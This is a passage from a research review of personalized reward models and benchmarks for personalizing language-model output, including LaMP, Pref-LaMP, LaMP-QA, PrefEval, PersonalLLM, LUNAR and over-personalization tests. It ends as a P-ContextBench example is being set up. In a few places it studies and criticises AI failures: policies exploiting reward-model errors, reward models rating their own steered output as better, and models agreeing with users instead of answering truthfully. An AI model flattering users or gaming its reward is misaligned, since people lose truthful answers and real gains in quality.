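*P-GenRM* tests this more directly. Its reward model reads three of a user's past choices, describes what the user seems to want, turns that description into a weighted rubric for the current question, and scores each response against it. On data from Arena users, its accuracy was 59.8% with one past choice and 72.7% with three. Accuracy fell to 66.9% when the researchers scored responses using only the choices of eight similar users, which suggests that the reward model learns something specific to the individual.

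The researchers then used P-GenRM to train Llama 3.1 8B in two ways. For DPO, P-GenRM chose the preferred response in each pair. For GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, it scored the responses. To evaluate the policies, the researchers put a user's past choices in the prompt and had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate from 1 to 5 how well each response suited the user. The original model averaged 2.954, the DPO policy 3.316 and the GRPO policy 3.354. A 70-billion-parameter Llama without this training scored 3.156.

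Using separate judges to evaluate a policy is better than using the reward model it was trained on. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that learning a reward from one person's limited feedback can make it easier for a policy to exploit the reward's errors. In this experiment, all three judges preferred both trained policies to the original model.

However, the experiment has no policy trained with a non-personal reward model. Preference training tends to raise language-model judges' ratings even when the reward has nothing to do with a particular user, as in Lan's experiments with Qwen, so some or all of the gain could be general improvement. The confidence intervals can't rule this out because they come from repeating the evaluation five times, which only measures how stable the scores are. A policy trained with the ordinary reward model from the paper's accuracy table would have been a suitable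 control.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (PReF) includes such a control. It compares responses optimized for a personal reward with responses optimized for a pooled one, and reports a win rate about 10% higher for the personal version on PRISM. However, GPT-4o-mini simulated the preferences used in this comparison. P-GenRM started from real users' choices but lacked the control. Users did not judge the new responses in either experiment.

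### What personalization costs in general ability

A policy could also become less capable even as it suits its user better. Dong and colleagues call this kind of loss the personalization tax. They took a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning, fine-tuned a copy on each user's preferences, and tested the copies on RewardBench, the general ranking test. Accuracy on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%.

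The loss depended on the dataset. With the real annotators' choices from TLDR, personal and general scores both stayed about the same. The losses were large on P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM, where the fine-tuned models also became much better at predicting their own users' choices. The preferences in these two datasets are synthetic and perfectly consistent, so the size of the loss may not carry over to real people.

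The study also measured the tax on reward models, not policies. It shows that a personalized reward model may become worse at recognizing an unsafe response or a faulty argument. A policy trained on its scores could pick up the same faults, but Dong and colleagues didn't train one. They also didn't test designs like LoRe, which keep the shared part fixed for new users and adjust only a few weights. Adjusting so little leaves less room for the reward model to lose general abilities, though it may still rank responses differently.

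Reward-guided decoding doesn't change the policy's weights, so its abilities return in full when λ is zero. The policy loses ability when the reward pushes it away from tokens it would otherwise have chosen, which could include a correct step in a calculation. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) ran ARGS with a general reward model on MMLU-Pro and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Repeating this test with a personal reward model at several values of λ would directly measure how much ability personalized policies lose. Neither Dong and colleagues nor Rezk and colleagues ran such a test.

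## Comparing output with what users wrote

When users aren't available to judge new responses, researchers can compare the responses with something the users have already written. For example, if a policy generates a title from a published paper's abstract, a program can compare it with the title the author chose.

### LaMP

*LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a benchmark with seven tasks. Each item has an input, a target that a user wrote or chose, and a profile of that user's earlier texts or choices. In three tasks the target is a label, such as the number of stars a customer gave a product. In the other four it is a short text: a journalist's headline, the title of a researcher's paper, an email subject line or a tweet.

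For the title task, Salemi and colleagues randomly picked one paper from each author with at least 50 papers. The model is given the abstract and has to write the title, with the author's other papers as the profile. The test set has 2,500 items, all from authors absent from the training data. A second version of each task tests later texts by people who are in the training data. Tweets have no abstract, so ChatGPT paraphrased each one, and the model has to turn the paraphrase back into something like the original.

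### Scoring a title by its words

LaMP scores the four text tasks with ROUGE, which counts the words that two texts share. In its usual form, ROUGE-1 is

> 2m / (a + b)

where a and b are the numbers of words in the two texts and m is the number of words they have in common. ROUGE-L uses the same formula, but m is the length of the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

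Suppose an author called a paper "Learning to Rank Search Results from Noisy Clicks", and a policy might propose any of three titles:

| Proposed title | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to Rank from Noisy Clicks in Web Search | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Training Search Engines on Unreliable Click Data | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Learning to Rank Search Results from Noisy Ratings | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The first proposal has nine words and shares seven of them with the author's eight-word title, so its ROUGE-1 is 14/17. Only six of the shared words are in the same order, because "search" has moved to the end, so its ROUGE-L is 12/17. The second proposal means almost the same as the author's title but shares only one word with it. Some programs also match "click" with "clicks", which would raise its score to 0.27. The third proposal gets the highest score even though it describes the wrong kind of data.

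BERTScore gives more credit for synonyms. A language model converts each word, in its context, into a list of numbers, and a program uses these lists to find the most similar word in the other text. The program averages the similarity of these best matches over the policy's words, then over the author's words, and takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. If the averages for the second proposal were 0.80 and 0.74, its BERTScore would be 0.77. "Unreliable" would now count as close to "noisy". But "ratings" may also be fairly close to "clicks", so the third proposal would still score well.

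Salemi and colleagues warned that neither kind of measure takes the user into account, so both may be unsuitable for personalized text. The user affects the score only through the target. A policy gets the same credit for matching a word any author would have used as for matching one typical of this author.

### What a user's own texts add

Salemi and colleagues tested how much the profile helps by fine-tuning a small model, FlanT5-base, with different information in the prompt. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores for new users. For the last column, the prompt included one text from the profile that a search program picked as relevant to the input. They tried two such programs, and the column shows the better score.

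| Task | No profile | One random text by the user | One relevant text by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 0.153 | 0.162 | 0.173 |
| Paper titles | 0.418 | 0.409 | 0.440 |
| Email subjects | 0.379 | 0.486 | 0.586 |
| Tweets | 0.509 | 0.514 | 0.524 |

On paper titles, a random earlier paper by the same author made the score slightly worse and was no more useful than a random paper by anyone (0.408). If authors had a recognizable way of writing titles that ROUGE could detect, any of their papers should have helped a little, but only a relevant paper did. The most likely reason is that someone who has written about noisy clicks before used some of the same technical terms in the earlier title. The improvement would then reflect the author's subject more than their taste.

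Scores improved far more on emails than on the other tasks. Even for emails, using a random email from anyone in the collection raised the score to 0.473, so nearly half of the improvement was not specific to the individual.

Larger models without fine-tuning gained less from the profile. GPT-3.5 rose from 0.387 to 0.390 on titles and FlanT5-XXL from 0.442 to 0.450, but both got slightly worse on tweets.

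### A shared test in a neighbouring field

Researchers still use LaMP, a test from 2023, in much the same way. *Beyond Isolated Behaviors* (2026), a method paper from June, reports ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L on the three text tasks with public data, omitting the emails because they are private. *Less Is Personal* (2026), from September, uses the same tasks and measures to compare a new way of selecting profile texts with eight other retrieval methods. The model that writes the text is now Qwen3.5-9B.

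This weakens the claim that personalization has no counterpart to MMLU and GSM8K. LaMP is a fixed test with thousands of items. A program does the scoring, the score doesn't depend on any reward model, and anyone can run the public tasks. The organizers even keep the answers to the test set to themselves, which limits leaks. (It also means that some papers, including *Beyond Isolated Behaviors*, report results on the validation set, so their scores aren't comparable with those from the test set.)

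LaMP's users are writers, though, and its policies write on their behalf. The papers on personalized reward models come from a different tradition and mostly tested their methods on datasets in which users compare a chatbot's responses. LaMP has no pairs of preferred and rejected responses, so nobody could train a personal reward model on it without adding some.

### Longer texts

Salemi and colleagues chose short texts partly because they are easier to score. *LongLaMP* (Kumar, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to four longer kinds of writing. The model completes an email, writes an abstract from a title and keywords, writes a product review from a short summary and a star rating, or expands a summary into a Reddit post. The users' own texts average about 90 tokens for emails, 145 to 160 for abstracts, 260 for Reddit posts and 300 for reviews.

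Adding the user's earlier texts usually raised the scores, but by very different amounts. GPT-3.5's ROUGE-1 on reviews by new users rose only from 0.275 to 0.286. Llama 2's ROUGE-L on emails rose from 0.111 to 0.299. People reuse greetings, signatures and whole sentences in their emails, so some of that gain may come from copying.

The measures also diverge more on long texts. Kumar and colleagues added METEOR, which counts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches. When GPT-3.5 wrote Reddit posts for new users, using the profile raised METEOR by 35% and ROUGE-1 by 5%, but lowered ROUGE-L by 2%. A researcher could therefore report a large gain or a small loss from personalization for the same posts, depending on the measure, and there are no user judgments to show which is right. Kumar and colleagues concede that these measures don't fully capture long or personalized writing, but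 defend them as a common basis for comparing models.

### Pref-LaMP

Pref-LaMP, the benchmark that Rezk and colleagues contributed, adds preference pairs to LaMP's title task. The preferred response to an abstract is the author's own title. To find a rejected one, a program searches for similar abstracts by other authors, picks one of them and takes its title. An invented pair shows the result:

> **Abstract:** a method for finding gearbox faults in wind turbines from vibration measurements
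>
> **Preferred:** Detecting Gearbox Faults in Wind Turbines from Vibration Data
>
> **Rejected:** Predicting Blade Damage in Offshore Turbines from Drone Images

Rezk and colleagues first asked a language model to write the rejected titles. A simple classifier could spot the machine-written titles, so a reward model could have scored well without learning anyone's preferences. They switched to titles by other people, which removed that shortcut.

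Researchers train the shared part of each reward model on data from 485 authors and test how well it adapts to 126 new authors, each with about 49 pairs. They can train a reward model on a new author's pairs, use it to steer a policy, and measure how similar the policy's titles are to the author's own with ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L or BERTScore.

Rezk and colleagues call Pref-LaMP the first benchmark with "ground-truth user completions". Taken literally, this is wrong, because Salemi and colleagues posted LaMP in April 2023, more than two and a half years earlier, and LongLaMP also predates Pref-LaMP. In their abstract, Rezk and colleagues limit the claim to personalized alignment benchmarks. The claim is more plausible if that means benchmarks that combine preference pairs with user-written targets for the same people. This combination is a real advance because it lets researchers check whether a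 reward model that ranks a user's pairs well also leads to text closer to the user's own.

### Large differences in accuracy, none in the output

With a 3-billion-parameter policy, the non-personal reward model and LoRe both reached a ROUGE-1 of 45.14, on a scale from 0 to 100. The same policy with no steering scored 44.86. The non-personal model had ranked 85.0% of the pairs correctly and LoRe only 65.6%, but this 19-point gap in accuracy made no difference to the titles' ROUGE-1 score.

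The titles in LaMP are about ten words long. If the generated title and the user's title each have ten words, each additional matching word adds 10 points to ROUGE-1, so a gain of 0.28 points amounts to one more matching word in every 36 titles. Steering with any of the reward models had almost no effect on ROUGE scores.

Part of this may come from how Rezk and colleagues set λ, the weight of the reward during generation. For Pref-LaMP, they chose the value with the best combination of ROUGE-1, fluency and policy accuracy. This procedure would tend to give a lower weight to a reward model that made the titles worse, which pulls the result back toward the unsteered policy. It also gave the reward-guided methods some help on the measure later used to evaluate them, so unfavourable settings do not explain their poor results.

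For policies of four sizes, Rezk and colleagues also calculated Kendall's τ between ROUGE-1 and three other measures: reward-model accuracy, policy accuracy, and how often a reward model prefers the output it steered. All 12 correlations were negative, from −0.19 to −0.02, but they are too weak to show that better reward models produce worse titles. With nine methods, chance could plausibly explain any τ between about −0.56 and 0.56. When methods differ by only hundredths of a point, their order is also mostly noise, so no measure could correlate strongly with it. The tie between LoRe and the non-personal model is better evidence than the correlations, and it shows that accuracy on the pairs made no practical difference on this task.

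### Reward models that approve of their own work

Many papers on reward-guided decoding report how often the steered response beats the unsteered one, as judged by the same reward model that did the steering. Pref-LaMP provides an independent score to compare with this win rate. The table lists the nine reward models that can steer a policy, with their win rates for the 3-billion-parameter policy.

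| Reward model | Accuracy on pairs | Prefers its own steered output |
|---|---|---|
| Non-personal | 85.0% | 99.9% |
| LoRe, alternating training | 85.0% | 96.3% |
| Non-personal, reward averaged over tokens | 84.7% | 89.4% |
| GenARM | 83.9% | 100.0% |
| MPU-Avg, a variant of MPU | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 73.8% |
| MPU | 65.3% | 61.5% |
| PReF | 51.5% | 56.1% |
| VPL | 43.6% | 50.5% |

GenARM's reward model scored the steered title higher than the unsteered one every time, although the steered titles had a slightly lower ROUGE-1. The non-personal model scored the titles it had steered higher in 99.9% of cases, with a gain of 0.28 points. These win rates are circular because each reward model scored text it had guided, so they show only that the steering took effect.

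Reward-model accuracy and win rate agree closely, with a Kendall's τ of about 0.76. Checking one against the other would therefore seem to confirm both, even though neither has any visible connection to what the users wrote.

It is still odd that a reward model could score nearly every title as improved when ROUGE scores hardly rose. ROUGE ignores punctuation and capital letters, and changing one word in a title barely affects the average. The reward models may have been pushing the policy toward some small feature of this kind. Comparing steered and unsteered titles side by side would help settle this.

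### Putting the author's titles in the prompt

The best results came from in-context learning, which uses no reward model. Rezk and colleagues put examples from the same author into the prompt, either choosing them at random or retrieving the most relevant ones. With the 7-billion-parameter policy, retrieved examples gave a ROUGE-1 of 48.9 and a BERTScore of 72.2, compared with about 46.0 and 70.8 for the best reward-guided methods. The paper's abstract gives the ROUGE-1 lead at this size as 3 to 5 points, but the difference between these scores is about 3. In ten-word titles, 3 points is roughly one more matching word in every three titles.

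In-context learning did better with larger policies and with more examples, up to the five that Rezk and colleagues tried. Steering with a reward model was slightly better than no steering for the two smallest policies, which had 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. In-context learning was clearly ahead from 3 billion parameters upward, so Rezk and colleagues recommend using retrieved examples instead of reward models at those sizes.

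That is good advice for tasks like this one. Retrieving examples takes little compute, and its winning margin was larger than any reward model's gain at 3 billion parameters. But the earlier LaMP results suggest that the advantage comes simply from shared vocabulary. In LaMP, a relevant paper by the same author helped with titles and a random one didn't, probably because related papers share technical terms. A prompt can include those terms, but a reward model has to compress an author's history into a few numbers, which can't hold a vocabulary.

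The comparison does not test retrieved examples from other authors on the same subject. If those helped as much as the author's own, in-context learning's advantage would come from supplying terminology. The examples in the prompt are also the same kind of text that the policy has to write. A chatbot user who has only asked about cooking and now asks about a mortgage provides no such examples.

### What a title can reveal about its author

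In the invented pair about wind turbines, a reader who knows nothing about the author can tell which title belongs to the abstract. Taking the rejected title from a paper with a similar abstract makes the choice harder, but that title still describes a different paper. The non-personal reward model, which has no information about individual authors, ranked 85% of the pairs correctly, and no personalized model did better. Accuracy on Pref-LaMP therefore mainly measures how well a reward model can match a title to an abstract.

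If the author's taste has little influence on which title is right, personalized reward models have little to gain over a pooled one, so their failure to beat it on this benchmark is weak evidence against personalization. The evidence against reward-guided decoding is stronger, because a reward model that is good at matching titles to abstracts should help a policy write a title that matches the abstract, and it hardly helped.

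A fairer comparison would pair the author's title with one that someone else wrote for the same abstract. Rezk and colleagues' experience with machine-written titles shows why this is hard to do cheaply.

The target titles may not be personal either. Salemi and colleagues grouped papers by author and kept people with at least 50, but they don't describe checking who wrote each title. Someone with that many papers will usually have had co-authors, so a student or colleague may have written some of the titles in that person's profile. Titles written by someone else are even weaker evidence of the author's taste.

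As with MMLU and GSM8K, a language model may have memorized some of the answers, since published titles appear all over the web. Salemi and colleagues raise this possibility for most of LaMP, which is why they included the private emails. Memorization would raise the scores of steered and unsteered policies alike, so it doesn't explain the differences between methods, but it leaves less room for personalization to improve the scores.

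Even a perfect title test would cover only a small part of what users disagree about, because a title can't be too long-winded, too technical or too blunt in the way a chatbot's answer can. Comparing titles with the user's own also gives low scores to good titles that are worded differently, like the second proposal in the worked example. Averaging over thousands of titles reduces the random part of this error, but a method that consistently words good titles differently from the user will still score too low.

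The last difficulty, which also applies to LaMP and LongLaMP, is that what people write isn't always what they want to read. A lawyer who writes long, careful emails may want a chatbot to answer in two lines. Guan and colleagues class posts, reviews and articles as implicit preferences, which only vaguely reflect how a user would judge a particular response. In their example of a useful post, the user complains that an explanation of quantum computing was too theoretical and asks for practical uses. That post is informative because the user says in it what they want, and its prose style would have been little help.

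This objection is much weaker for a writing assistant. Someone who asks for a draft email in their own name wants it to sound like them, so their real emails are a sensible target.

### Needs that users stated with their questions

*LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025) uses a kind of user-written text that is closer to what people want to receive. A post on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange has a title, which is usually the question, and a longer description of what the person needs to know and why. The policy sees only the title and the person's earlier posts. A language model turns the hidden description into a rubric, and another checks how well the policy's answer covers it.

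Suppose someone asks how to keep bread fresh. The hidden description explains that they live alone, have no freezer and once got ill from mouldy bread. The rubric might then have three points: storage without a freezer, amounts for one person, and signs of early mould. The judge gives each point 0, 1 or 2, and the score is

> (1/n) Σ sᵢ/2

where n is the number of points and sᵢ is the mark for point i. An answer that covers storage fully, mentions amounts briefly and ignores mould gets (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.5.

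Salemi and Zamani used Gemini 1.5 Pro to remove questions that have the same factual answer for everybody and questions whose descriptions didn't make clear what a good answer should cover. This left 2,830 test questions on arts and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, and society and culture. *Personalized RewardBench* has the same number of pairs, and its questions and rubrics appear to come from this dataset. Annotators checked the rubrics for 100 questions against the descriptions and rated the rubrics about 4.9 out of 5.

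The benchmark has no reference text to match, so an answer in unexpected words can still get full marks. The table shows average scores over the three subject areas. In the last column, a separate model, trained on the rubrics in the training set, first uses the question and some retrieved posts to predict what the person will want covered.

| Policy | Question only | With retrieved posts | With posts and predicted needs |
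|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.327 | 0.400 | 0.457 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.416 | 0.428 | 0.453 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.468 | 0.471 | 0.534 |

The retrieved posts alone helped Gemma 2 a lot and GPT-4o-mini hardly at all. On lifestyle questions, they made both Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o-mini worse. In-context learning looks weaker here than it did on paper titles, and this task is more like ordinary chatbot use. A user's earlier posts do contain information specific to that user, since scores fell when the posts came from someone else.

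Predicting the person's needs first gave the best score with every policy, but some of that gain may not depend on the person's history. After training on thousands of rubrics, the predictor could have learned what people who ask about bread usually want to know. Scores rose as it received more of the person's posts, which suggests that the history contributed too. Comparing it with a predictor trained on questions alone would show how much.

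Salemi and Zamani also gave Qwen2.5 the real rubric, to see how well it would do with a perfect prediction. They report gains of 155% to 208%, depending on the subject. These figures make sense as ratios, with the new scores roughly 1.5 to 2 times the old ones. They can't be increases on top of the earlier scores, which were already between 0.35 and 0.52, because the scale stops at 1. The policy could write a much better answer once it knew what the person wanted, so most of the difficulty was in working that out.

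### How far to trust the rubric scores

The score depends on the judge model. With a Qwen2.5 judge of 0.5 billion parameters, answers averaged 0.94, and the judge agreed with human annotators on the better of two answers only 48% of the time. With a 32-billion-parameter judge, the average fell to 0.44 and agreement rose to 73%. Scores from different judges are therefore not comparable, whereas ROUGE, despite its faults, gives the same score no matter who computes it.

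The annotators weren't the people who had asked the questions, so the 73% measures agreement with another outsider who had read the description. Two annotators compared 100 pairs of answers, all written by Qwen2.5, from the second and third methods in the table. They preferred the answer based on predicted needs in 35% of cases and the other in 26%, a difference that could easily be chance, and called the rest ties.

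The rubric also only rewards coverage. Salemi and Zamani acknowledge that people leave things out of their descriptions, sometimes because they don't know what to ask for, and they decided not to penalize an answer for anything the description doesn't mention. This is fair to the policy, but it means that irrelevant material doesn't lower the score. A long answer that touches on every possible concern could score higher than a short one written for this person, even if the person would have found it tiresome. The score shows whether an answer covers the right subjects but is a poor guide to whether its tone or length is right.

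The set-up is also artificial, because LaMP-QA hides information that a chatbot would normally see. The people on Stack Exchange described what they needed along with their question, and LaMP-QA withholds that description to test whether a policy can guess it. That is a reasonable test for a system that is supposed to know its user, but nobody has measured how much of a person's present need their old posts could reveal. If someone has never mentioned a freezer, no method can infer that they don't have one. The highest achievable score is unknown, but it is surely below the score Qwen2.5 reached when given the real rubric.

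### Newer benchmarks

Su, Liu and colleagues object in *CoPA* that most tests of personalized answers depend on surface similarity or on criteria that researchers devised by hand. They instead looked for cases where a person's choice went against the community consensus, and derived six factors that explain why individuals differ. The benchmark uses these factors to score answers for 1,985 user profiles. *A Personalized Conversational Benchmark* is closer to LaMP. It draws on Reddit conversations in ten subject areas and includes a task in which the model writes text for a particular user, with the surrounding conversation as context. However, its headline gain of 198% is for classifying sentiment and doesn't measure the quality of the writing.

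Of the two, *CoPA* deals more directly with the weakness in Pref-LaMP. A reward model with no information about the author could get 85% of the title pairs right because the pairs usually had an answer that anyone would have chosen. When a person has rejected the popular answer, a policy that relies on general taste tends to choose wrongly.

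## Tests built from written profiles and simulated users

A benchmark made from people's own texts can only cover what those people wrote. Researchers can avoid this limit by inventing the user. For example, they can make the user someone who dislikes jazz, mention this early in a conversation, and later ask for things to do in New Orleans. A response that recommends a jazz club is then wrong. The answer key is correct by definition, because the designers chose the user's preferences. An invented user also never changes their mind, so the noise ceiling that limits tests on real people's choices disappears, though scoring errors remain.

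### Preferences stated in a conversation

The jazz example comes from PrefEval, which Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* It has 3,000 hand-curated preference-query pairs on 20 topics. The designers chose queries for which an answer that ignores the user tends to break the preference, as a standard list of New Orleans attractions would. This avoids the main problem with Pref-LaMP, where a reward model could rank most title pairs correctly without knowing anything about the author. In one version, the model writes a response and a language model judges whether it follows the preference. In another, the model picks from fixed options, so a program can score it. Zhao, Hong and colleagues conclude that models' ability to adapt to users' preferences "remains limited".

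Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, made the conversations longer and the preferences harder to spot. Their benchmark, RealPref, has 100 synthetic users with 13 preferences each. Ten of these appear in the conversation history, and the model has to infer the other three from them. A user who dislikes gyms, for instance, might say so outright, or remark that it's hard to understand how people drag themselves onto a treadmill every day. In the least direct form, the user tries a gym in one session, gives up in the next, and later reports enjoying a dance class. Unrelated chat extends the history to as many as 247,000 tokens.

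A language model graded free-text answers from 1 to 5 on awareness of the preference, alignment with it, and general quality. Scores fell as histories grew longer and preferences became less direct. At a fixed length of 142,000 tokens, they fell further when most of the unrelated chat came between the preference and the question. At that length, adding one sentence to remind GPT-5 to consider the user's past preferences helped about as much as retrieving the relevant passages. The reminder contained no information about the user, so in many cases the model could find the preference but hadn't used it.

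The multiple-choice version was less trustworthy. Suppose a user dislikes seafood, and the options are three seafood restaurants and a steakhouse. A model that knows nothing about the user can pick the steakhouse because it is the odd one out. Models scored far above the 25% expected from guessing. When Guo and colleagues presented the same options one at a time as true-or-false questions, scores were closer to the 50% expected from guessing in that format. A test with a fixed answer key and automatic scoring can therefore still measure something other than personalization.

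The free-text scores have a different weakness, because the awareness grade depends on the model mentioning any preference it takes into account. A response that leaves out the jazz clubs without explaining why can lose marks. The results also come from a single run of each test. Guo and colleagues fairly describe RealPref as a controlled diagnostic, not a complete simulation of real users.

### Users made from reward models

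Stated preferences leave out tastes that people have never put into words. PersonalLLM, the benchmark by Zollo and colleagues, represents each simulated user's taste as a weighted mixture of ten public reward models instead of a written description. LoRe's formula has the same form, but PersonalLLM uses it as the answer key rather than as the method under test. The formula can score any response to any prompt, including new ones, whereas a recorded choice only compares two particular responses.

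Zollo and colleagues drew each user's weights at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which makes them add up to 1. A parameter α controls how even the weights are. The main experiments used α = 0.05, which gives an expected sum of squared weights of (α + 1)/(10α + 1) = 0.7. A user's largest weight is always at least the sum of that user's squared weights, so it averages at least 0.7. Most simulated users are therefore close to one of the ten reward models, with small weights on the others.

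They still disagree more than users simulated in the usual way, by asking a model to judge as a person of a certain age or profession would. The most popular of the eight responses won a majority of the votes on about half the prompts with the mixtures, and on nearly 90% with role-played personas. Zollo and colleagues also gave their simulated users questions from US opinion surveys. The distribution of answers scored 0.839 for similarity to the public's, where 1 is a perfect match. That is higher than any language model scored in the study that introduced the comparison. But the score compares only the overall mix of opinions, which could match even if none of the simulated users resembled a real person.

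In one experiment, Llama 3 8B saw up to five examples of a user's preferences before answering a new prompt, and the user's formula scored the answer. Examples of responses the user liked worked best. However, the model also beat its score without examples when it was shown the user's least favourite responses, falsely labelled as favourites. Zollo and colleagues point out that stronger models had written all the examples. A policy can therefore raise its score by imitating better writing, without learning anything about the user. PersonalLLM also lacks some of the independence that makes GSM8K useful, because a policy trained against similar reward models could learn to exploit errors those models share with the answer key.

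### People choosing for an invented person

In *PersonaFeedback*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) again used people, but as judges rather than users. They expanded 20 real profiles into 1,700 invented ones and used 200 of these for the benchmark. For each question, models wrote responses with access to all, part or none of the profile. Nine evaluators read the profile and chose the response that was most helpful and best suited to that profile, and the majority's choice became the correct answer.

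The benchmark has 8,298 pairs of responses in three tiers. Each easy pair contains the evaluators' choice and a more generic or unsuitable response. Medium and hard pairs contain responses of similar quality. The evaluators agreed strongly on the medium pairs and moderately on the hard ones. Tao and colleagues discarded pairs with weaker agreement, which makes the answer key more consistent but also removes the questions where it is least clear what would suit the person.

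The tested model reads the profile and picks one of the two responses. GPT-4.1 had the highest overall accuracy, 80.0%, but no model exceeded 71.5% on the hard pairs for either type of question. When the models were given excerpts from material linked to the persona instead of the profile, they usually did no better than with no personal information.

Length explains part of the results. PersonaFeedback includes a check in which a reward model rated how verbose each response was. On easy pairs with questions written for a specific persona, the correct response was the more verbose one 84% of the time. Always picking the more verbose response would therefore score close to GPT-4.1, which got 90.6% of the same pairs right with the full profile. On the hard pairs, that rule would be right 61% of the time, compared with 69.1% for GPT-4.1. A model could therefore get much of its score without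 using the profile. As with reward-model accuracy, a basic limit of PersonaFeedback is that the tested model never writes a response.

### Simulated conversations

None of these tests let the assistant ask questions, as a real one can. Zhao, Vania and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaLens*, therefore tested entire conversations. They took the demographic details of 1,500 real people from the PRISM dataset and used a language model to invent preferences and a history of requests for each. The benchmark combines these profiles with 111 tasks in 20 domains, such as booking a restaurant or planning a trip. One language model plays the user in a conversation with the assistant under test. Another uses the conversation and the profile to judge whether the assistant completed the task and to grade personalization from 1 to 4.

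The researchers ran about 4,100 of the 122,133 combinations of user and task, using 50 profiles. The seven assistants completed 89% to 96% of tasks in a single domain but averaged only 1.9 to 2.3 for personalization.

The researchers conclude that personalization could improve a lot. But the assistants they compared had not seen the profile and knew only what the simulated user told them during the conversation. When Claude 3 Sonnet received a summary of the user's past requests, its score on these tasks rose from 2.13 to 2.59. Giving it only the user's demographic details raised the score to 2.16. Park and colleagues likewise found that demographics did little to predict real people's survey answers. The comparison unfairly favored the summaries, though, because the language model wrote them from the preferences that the judge was checking.

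### Invented app histories

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *LUNAR*, replaced written preferences with records of what users did. They generated 12 weeks of app activity for each of 150 users, 143,008 records in all, covering clothing, food, housing and travel. They used anonymized logs from a commercial service to guide details such as timing and spending, then removed the real records. Each user has two queries.

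The pipeline produces the key for a query by first having a language model write a generic answer. It then identifies what information about the user would improve that answer, finds or writes records that supply it, and turns those records into a rubric. In one example, a user asks for boarding advice at 06:42. The records show a flight at 08:35, a can of sunscreen spray bought at the airport, and a booking for a children's themed hotel room. The rubric gives credit for telling the user to hurry, explaining the rules on sprays, and advising on flying with a child.

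GPT-5.1 gives each response two grades from 1 to 5, one for how much of the rubric it covers and one for how deeply it personalizes the advice. The depth grade includes a "swap test", in which GPT-5.1 judges whether the advice would still hold if the user's data were replaced with someone else's. If it would, the depth grade can be at most 3, even if the response mentions the right flight. The table shows the average of the two grades for four of the 19 models.

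| Model | No records | All records | Relevant records only | 30 retrieved records | Stored summary facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 2.25 | 3.90 | 4.02 | 3.13 | 2.90 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.27 | 3.83 | 4.07 | 3.15 | 2.97 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.12 | 3.11 | 3.39 | 2.86 | 2.69 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.81 | 1.81 | 2.41 | 2.06 | 1.87 |

Every model did better when the researchers removed the irrelevant records, so selecting the right facts is part of the difficulty. But when all models had the same relevant records, scores ranged from 2.41 to 4.07, so models also differ in how well they use those facts. Retrieval and memory systems, which are cheaper than putting the whole history in the prompt, lowered the strongest models' scores by most of a point or more.

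The hotel room example shows how much the answer key depends on the designers. A response earns credit for inferring that a child is travelling, but there is no real traveller to confirm it. A real guest might have taken the room because it was the only one left. The benchmark also builds each query around facts about the user that should improve the answer, so a high personalization score doesn't show that a model will leave such facts out when it should.

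### When personal facts don't belong in the answer

Several benchmarks published in 2026 test for over-personalization, or using information about a user where it should not affect the response. *OP-Bench* (2026) covers irrelevant use of stored facts, excessive agreement with the user, and repetition. Responses became less varied when models had access to memories of the user. In case studies with GPT-4o-mini, prompting the model to reason about whether a memory was relevant reduced irrelevant mentions but had less effect on repetition and deference to the user's beliefs.

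Another benchmark, PersistBench, measures how often facts from one area of a user's life affect answers about another, and how often stored beliefs lead a model to agree with the user instead of answering truthfully. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on it. The paper's best method sorted the stored facts by area of life instead of putting them in a single list, and reduced the rate of influence between areas by 8.8% on average.

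Other tests measure whether a model applies a preference only when it should. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this with messages to third parties. Someone who likes jokes and emoji in a chat probably doesn't want them in a letter to the tax office. A model that applied every stored preference would do well on PrefEval but badly on a test like this. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) also tests whether models use a memory when they should and in the right way, and classifies their errors.

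The answer keys for these tests depend on what their designers consider relevant, and designers can disagree. LUNAR gives credit for connecting a shopping record to a flight, whereas PersistBench penalizes some uses of information from one area of life in another. Sorting memories by area could therefore raise a model's PersistBench score and lower its LUNAR score. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asks users which response they prefer instead of setting a rule in advance.

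LUNAR separately checks whether responses are intrusive. GPT-5.1 graded each response from 1 to 5 for privacy, taking off marks when the response labelled the user (as "budget-conscious", for instance), recited records the question didn't call for, or lectured the user about past choices. These grades measure whether the wording might make the user uncomfortable, not whether anyone else could see the data.

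Models that personalized more tended to get lower privacy grades. Ten of the 19 models scored above 3 for personalization, and four of those, including Gemini Flash, scored below 3 for privacy. But the other six scored above 3 on both, so a model can personalize strongly without getting a low privacy grade. One of the six, Kimi-K2.6, was only 0.07 points behind Gemini Flash on personalization. The prompt's instructions to cite relevant amounts, places and times while avoiding unnecessary disclosure may also have affected the grades.

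### One question, from hidden fact to score

Brown, Bari and colleagues (2026), in *P-ContextBench*, tested whether models can work out facts about a person from scattered messages and calendar entries, and then act on them. Their benchmark has 100 invented people, 10,088 hidden facts and 4,810 questions. In one of those questions, a user who feels fine this week asks whether to skip "the little pill" for a couple of days. The item takes shape as follows:

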